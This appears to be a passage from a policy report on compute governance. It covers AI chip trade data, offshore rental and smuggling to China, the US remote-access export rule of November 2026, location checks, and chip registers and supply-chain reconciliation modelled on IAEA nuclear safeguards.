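Trade statistics can show changes in where servers go. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Their rank is out of proportion to the size of their economies. It is consistent with both a boom in data centres for foreign customers and diversion to China, and import totals alone can't distinguish between them.

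Customs product codes are too broad to count chips. The first six digits, which countries share, classify a machine by its general type, such as a data-processing unit, and not by the accelerator inside it. A $1 billion rise in a country's server imports could mean about 3,300 eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each, with about 27,000 accelerators in total, or 100,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each, with none. A high average value per machine or per kilogram suggests AI servers but doesn't identify the chip.

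Servers also cross several borders before anyone installs them. Contract manufacturers assemble many servers in Taiwan or Mexico for American data centres, so a large flow from Mexico to the United States shows where servers are assembled more than who designed or made the chips. If a $300,000 server goes from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Malaysia, the two countries' exports add up to $600,000 for one server. The H200 arrangement adds another border crossing. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that chips made in Taiwan faced the tariff when they entered the United States before going on to China.

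Researchers can compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, subtracting re-exports where a country reports them. A gap between the two figures may still come from shipping time, different valuations or different country-of-origin rules. Smugglers also mislabel goods, so the shipments that matter most may not appear under a customs code for computers.

Records for individual companies are more useful, as the Megaspeed case suggests. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia publishes or shares those figures, investigators could check each site's imports against its power use.

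### Chinese developers renting chips abroad

No public dataset counts the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and the known cases give little indication of how many there are. Epoch AI names ByteDance as one of Oracle's AI cloud customers. US officials and news reports have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that the models were trained on Blackwells. Even if the study is right, the weights can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre elsewhere.

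The investment bank Jefferies expected a new American rule on remote access to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the next year by $44–62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At 2025 prices of a little under $20,000 per H100e, even the lower figure would buy more than 2 million H100e, over three times Epoch's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because some of the money would have gone on networking equipment and the forecast covers future purchases, but it suggests that renting could matter more than smuggling. Kress said the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

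The legality of renting chips abroad was unclear for years. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Then in October 2023 it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, without saying whether renting out computing power counted. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described offshore rental as generally permitted.

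The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, around a sixth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the licence threshold low. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

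BIS adds up the computing power at data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between buildings. American operators abroad get no exemption. An exporter must check who the data centre's customers are, and if the operator won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The main exception covers systems used only to recommend products or content.

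The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipment. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers only transactions among preapproved companies.

BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls this and similar claims "contestable". WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access, but Congress hasn't passed it.

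### The case for and against restricting rental

Supporters of the rule argue that a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. BIS (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, says China has used such loopholes for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which is some evidence that rented chips matter to Chinese developers.

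Opponents can point out that a cloud company keeps control of the chips it rents out. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in a CNAS commentary that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. A cloud company can end a contract and has records of who is using its chips, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a server smuggled into the country. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

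Restricting legal rental also makes smuggling more attractive. The National Law Review article suggests there was little reason to divert chips to China when renting them out seemed to be legal. Developers who lose access may instead buy more from Huawei, giving it revenue to improve its chips, although Huawei already can't meet demand. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia lose customers under the rule and have to pay for checks on who owns the remaining ones.

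The control argument for rental is sound in principle, but only if someone uses that control. Operators had little reason to examine paying customers while rental seemed legal, and a 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities never became a binding rule. BIS could make monitored rental possible by granting licences on condition that operators report large training runs. If it refuses nearly all applications, the US government will lose that source of information and will have to rely on enforcement to stop displaced customers from turning to smugglers.

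### Checking where chips are

CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. BIS could require periodic proof as a condition of an export licence. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

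A chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km from it. Singapore is more than 1,500 km from mainland China, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away but never closer, so an honest owner with a poor connection might fail the test. A chip in China could pass only if someone had copied its key to a machine elsewhere.

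The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on restricted chips. Nvidia has argued publicly against building "kill switches" or back doors into its chips, because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American hardware. The concern about trust is real, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. The security objection applies much more to remote shutdown than to location checks, because a chip can answer a timed challenge without giving anyone the power to disable it. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets data-centre owners track where their own chips are.

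Owners can avoid an optional location check by leaving it off. If the check were compulsory, investigators would still have to find out why a chip had stopped responding. Location checks also can't detect remote rental, because a chip in Malaysia would pass whether its user was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

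## What supply data can do for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through access to computing hardware or information about it. Public estimates of chip sales are accurate enough for some of this work, such as judging how far one country is ahead of another. They can't rule out secret training of a forbidden model, because an error of a few per cent in the world total could hide several very large clusters. To do that, governments would need records that track individual chips from the factory, and so far a public system of this kind has only been proposed.

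### The accuracy each use needs

Of the uses for supply data, forecasting a country's computing capacity requires the least accuracy. The computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a forecast by about nine months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the true figure were twice that, a government planning around a large American lead would hardly need to change its plans.

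Rough estimates can also show whether export controls have kept China's total computing power far below America's, but not whether a particular rule has reduced smuggling. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, with an interval of 110,000 to 751,000. If a new rule halved the trade, the new figure of 140,000 would still be within that interval. Enforcement officials need records for individual companies, like the import and site counts that exposed the gap at Megaspeed. Market data can at least suggest where to look, as the unexplained HBM purchases of late 2024 did.

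The accuracy needed to measure unequal access depends on who is being compared. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and no plausible error would make that distribution look even. Ansari cites research that places some countries in a "Compute Desert", and classifying a country this way mostly requires knowing whether it has any large AI data centres. Small users are much harder to see in supply data. If 10,000 university groups had eight H100s each, their 80,000 chips would be 0.4% of the world total, so a more accurate total wouldn't help much in measuring their access. Researchers would need to know who asked for computing time, how much they got and how long they waited.

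Verifying a limit on AI development requires far more accurate supply data than the other three uses do, because inspectors may be looking for a single cluster among all the world's AI chips.

### What a 5% error could hide

Suppose an agreement banned unsupervised clusters of 200,000 H100s. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so an error of 5% would be:

20 million × 0.05 = 1 million H100e = 5 clusters × 200,000

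At 30% of its rated 16-bit speed, each cluster could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 46 times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Assuming only a 5% error is optimistic, since Epoch has made single corrections as large as 1 million H100e. A 5% error also represents more chips every year as cumulative sales grow. If those sales reach 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, 5% of them will be enough for 11 such clusters.

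An estimation error doesn't mean that anyone is hiding chips. But a government that finds nothing odd in market data learns very little about whether a hidden cluster exists.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster by subtracting the chips that investigators could trace from the world total. Using Epoch's data, they count 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too. That would leave about a million chips, roughly the most one hidden cluster could contain.

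This limit is weaker than it looks. The 20.2 million "chips" are probably H100 equivalents, since they match Epoch's total in that unit. Many of the 15.7 million with a "known owner" were attributed by assigning a share of Nvidia's revenue to a company, and nobody outside the company counted its chips. A 5% error in the total would be at least as large as the million left over.

Actual proposals tend to set limits well below 200,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's review. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The table converts the limits in the review into H100s, using the H100's 16-bit speed.

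| Limit on a cluster | What the proposal requires above it | H100s | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations a second | Ban | about 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁹ operations a second | Ban | about 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 10¹⁸ operations a second | Licence | about 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | Licence | about 100 | 0.0005% |
| 16 H100e | Monitoring | 16 | 0.00008% |

Better price data won't make estimates of the world total of AI chips accurate to within 0.05%. Market estimates are accurate enough for national forecasts, broad judgements about export controls, and comparisons between countries or large owners, but enforcing controls against particular buyers and verifying limits both require records of individual chips.

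### Reconciling wafers, dies, memory and servers

A verified account would work like a set of company books that have to agree with one another. Every company in the chain would declare what it received, passed on, scrapped and still held:

opening stock + received = passed on + scrapped + closing stock

The quantity one company reports passing on must also equal the quantity the next reports receiving. The table follows 1,000 wafers of B300 dies, using the same illustrative yields as the earlier calculation for a million B300s.

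| Company | Receives or makes | Passes on | Scraps or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 1,000 wafers with 60,000 dies | 42,000 working dies | 18,000 failed dies |
| Memory maker | 168,000 HBM stacks, after testing | 168,000 stacks | none |
| Packager | 42,000 dies and 168,000 stacks | 19,950 working packages | 1,050 failed packages |
| Server maker | 19,950 packages | 277 racks of 72 | 6 packages in stock |
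| Data centre | 277 racks | none | 19,944 installed chips |

If the packager reported only 41,000 dies, inspectors would have to account for the other 1,000, enough for about 500 B300s. Most gaps would have ordinary explanations, such as a shipment still in transit on the reporting date. Inspectors would check transport records first, then count the stock at both ends, and treat the dies as missing only if neither explained the gap.

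The most obvious way to hide chips is to report working dies as scrap. Making a million B300s takes about 50,000 wafers, which hold 3 million dies. If the foundry reported that 65% of the dies worked when 70% did, it would hide 150,000 good dies, enough for about 71,000 finished chips, or 178,000 H100e. Inspectors would therefore have to test samples of the rejected dies and watch the rejects being destroyed.

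The other companies' records make this fraud harder. Turning the hidden dies into B300s would also require 600,000 HBM stacks and a packaging line, and both would leave gaps in those records. This check is weaker for accelerators without HBM or advanced packaging, such as Groq's first chip.

Reconciliation could have helped in the Huawei case. TSMC presumably recorded the wafers that Huawei obtained through Sophgo, but under Sophgo's name. A rule requiring every customer to account for its dies after delivery would have forced Sophgo either to show the finished chips or to give a false account of them.

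### The comparison with nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar with uranium and plutonium. Operators declare what enters and leaves each part of a plant, and inspectors compare the expected stock with a physical measurement. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

Nuclear inspectors also face the problem of small errors in large totals. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If a plant processed 8 tonnes a year and could measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

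Finished chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Inspectors can count them individually, as they do sealed fuel assemblies. An inspector who counts 19,944 chips might miscount or be shown fakes, but the count has no measurement error.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. Ansari points out that nuclear material gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, while a smuggled accelerator looks like any other electronics. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays about the same, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI model. A register, like a location check, doesn't show what people use a chip for, so even a perfect register would need to be combined with checks on use.

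Another difference is that anyone who obtains the weights of a dangerous model can copy them at almost no cost, and hardware data cannot show how many copies exist.

### Proposals for chip registers and factory monitoring

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, member countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into declared facilities. They would also submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where these exist, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

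The treaty would also cover production. Monitoring would begin with HBM and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging, assembly and installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could cap annual production so that no country built up a stockpile before withdrawing. The draft leaves some of the hardest details, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring factories, to annexes that nobody has written yet.

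A registry of chips is relatively easy to set up technically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates a national register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips, which takes less work than checking them all. If 2,000 of the 200,000 chips at a site were missing, a check of 300 random serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 200 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

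This calculation assumes that nobody can copy a serial number onto another chip. Ansari describes one possible safeguard, physical unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny random differences from manufacturing, but says they need more research. One proposal Ansari summarises is to record serial numbers on a blockchain. That would make old entries hard to alter, but it wouldn't stop a company from making a false one.

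In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with an internationally certified system for regulating advanced AI could import the best chips. The scheme would start with unique chip IDs and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records of every transfer and random audits, and later add security features on the chips.

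Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories. The overlap among the proposals is less impressive than it seems because the field is small. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of two of the eight, and Koopmanschap is an author of another.

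### Why proponents think it could work

The main argument is that very few companies would have to take part in compute governance. Belfield notes that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories making the newest AI chips. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors over 700 declared facilities.

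A secret factory would also be very hard to build, because it would need years of manufacturing experience and lithography machines, which come from a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether, because there are so few factories to shut. This is technically feasible, but the same factories also make processors for phones and PCs, so a threat to shut them might not be credible.

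These counts refer mostly to leading-edge chips. A system that covered only the factories that make them would miss Huawei's Ascends and other chips made on older processes. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by defining advanced chips to include those made on processes as old as 28 nm, which brings in many more factories, and by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. Eleven of Huawei's 950PRs would exceed it, but it would take 32 to exceed the speed limit.

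### Objections and replies

Even a perfect register of new chips would leave out the ones already sold. Scher and Thiergart say that millions of AI chips exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Large sites are fairly easy to find. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but none of the four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

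Proponents reply that governments have other tools, including sales records, compulsory declarations and rewards for whistleblowers. They also argue that time helps, because if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 will be less than a fifth of all those sold by the end of 2027. But a falling share does not reduce the number of chips that already exist. The roughly 660,000 H100e that smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025 would still be enough for three clusters of 200,000, however many registered chips there were elsewhere. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts this point and warns that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile unregistered chips.

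A register covering TSMC and the three large HBM makers could support export controls without China's cooperation, but it couldn't verify a worldwide limit, since Huawei alone may make 880,000 H100e in 2026. Scher and colleagues therefore build their treaty around an agreement between the United States and China, and it wouldn't work without China. They would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. They suggest that Taiwan could join in practice without signing, as it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States.

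Chipmakers would object to giving inspectors their yields, customers and production plans, which competitors want to see. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed at the gates of some former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. Gate checks would work less well for chips, because a crate's weight doesn't reveal what the dies inside can do. Inspectors would also have to know the yield to check the scrap. Chipmakers could therefore keep this information from the public and competitors, but not from the inspectors.

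Costs depend mostly on how small a cluster the system has to find. Twenty factories would need fewer inspectors than the nuclear industry does, but there are many more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, most of which probably contain few AI chips or none. Delay could cost more than inspection. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so holding every shipment for a week would tie up about $9 billion of products. Vendors could avoid most of this delay by giving notice while the chips were still in packaging and testing, which take about eight weeks.

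The most serious long-term objection is that monitoring gives countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip development, while very loose ones let smuggling continue. Belfield responds by proposing access to the best chips as a reward for joining. This is a reasonable answer for most countries, which couldn't build a competitive chip industry anyway. It is much less convincing for China, which has seen American export policy change repeatedly and has lately been turning down chips that the US would let it buy.

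### Whether the opportunity is closing

Ansari argues that governments can impose rules on chip hardware only while production stays concentrated, and suggests that this period could end between about 2032 and 2036. The dates come from two scenarios, not a measured trend. They matter most for security features built into the chips. Ansari cites estimates that these features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, which is too late in the worse scenario.

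A production register doesn't need new hardware, so this deadline threatens it less. Production outside China also hasn't spread much so far. TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan don't change who keeps the records. Packaging is spreading faster, and CXMT is becoming another maker of HBM, but these changes add only a few companies to monitor. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips will remain considerably easier than finding old ones, and that a new manufacturing method that doesn't need huge factories is unlikely in the near term.

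The falling need for computing power is a more immediate problem. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 200,000 H100s today would need about 2,500 in four years at the low rate, or about 56 in two years at the high rate. This wide range makes any forecast uncertain, but even at the low rate, the cluster would shrink below the size that satellites can reliably find.

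Developers may also be able to spread training over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than the leading developers' models, and it isn't clear that the method can keep up. If it does, a ban on large clusters will be much less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before production tracking does, because a register lists every chip, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in.

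The claim is about right for finding chips that are already untracked, but too pessimistic about counting new ones. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument is stronger for a register, which is fairly cheap and could later be abandoned, than for restrictions on who may buy chips. If 2026 sales come to about 25 million H100e, each quarter without a register adds about 6 million H100e to the stock that inspectors might one day have to trace.

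### What each reporting duty would reveal

Governments could start without a treaty by requiring companies at one stage of the AI chip supply chain to report what they make or operate.

| Who reports | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Law as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | Dies made for each designer, including those for chips without HBM | Which dies become working chips, and where they go | US rule on checking designers, but no general count |
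| Packagers | Finished accelerators of each type | Unconventional chips, if the duty covers only advanced packaging | Same US rule, but no general count |
| Memory makers | HBM sold to each buyer, including unknown accelerator designers | Chips that use other kinds of memory | US controls on HBM sales to China, but no general count |
| Cloud companies | Chips in operation, their location and who rents them | Smuggled chips and private clusters | US checks on some foreign data centres, but no general register |

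If a government could get reports from only one of the four groups, foundries would probably be the most useful choice, because there are few leading-edge foundries and every accelerator needs a logic die, whatever its memory or packaging. Packagers could give the best count of finished chips, and comparing their reports with the foundries' would reveal dies that went missing in between. Only cloud companies could help verify a limit on training, because the other three groups don't know how the chips are used.

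The American foundry rule of January 2025 comes closest to a reporting duty on manufacturers, since as first issued it required reports on some sales involving newer chip designers. It is meant to stop restricted chips from reaching China, so it doesn't produce a total for all customers.

Cloud companies briefly had a broader reporting duty under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 requires checks and reports only for some data centres abroad. Malaysia's planned disclosures of GPU imports could become the closest thing to a national register.

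The EU AI Act relies on developers' own figures to apply its training-compute threshold. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.
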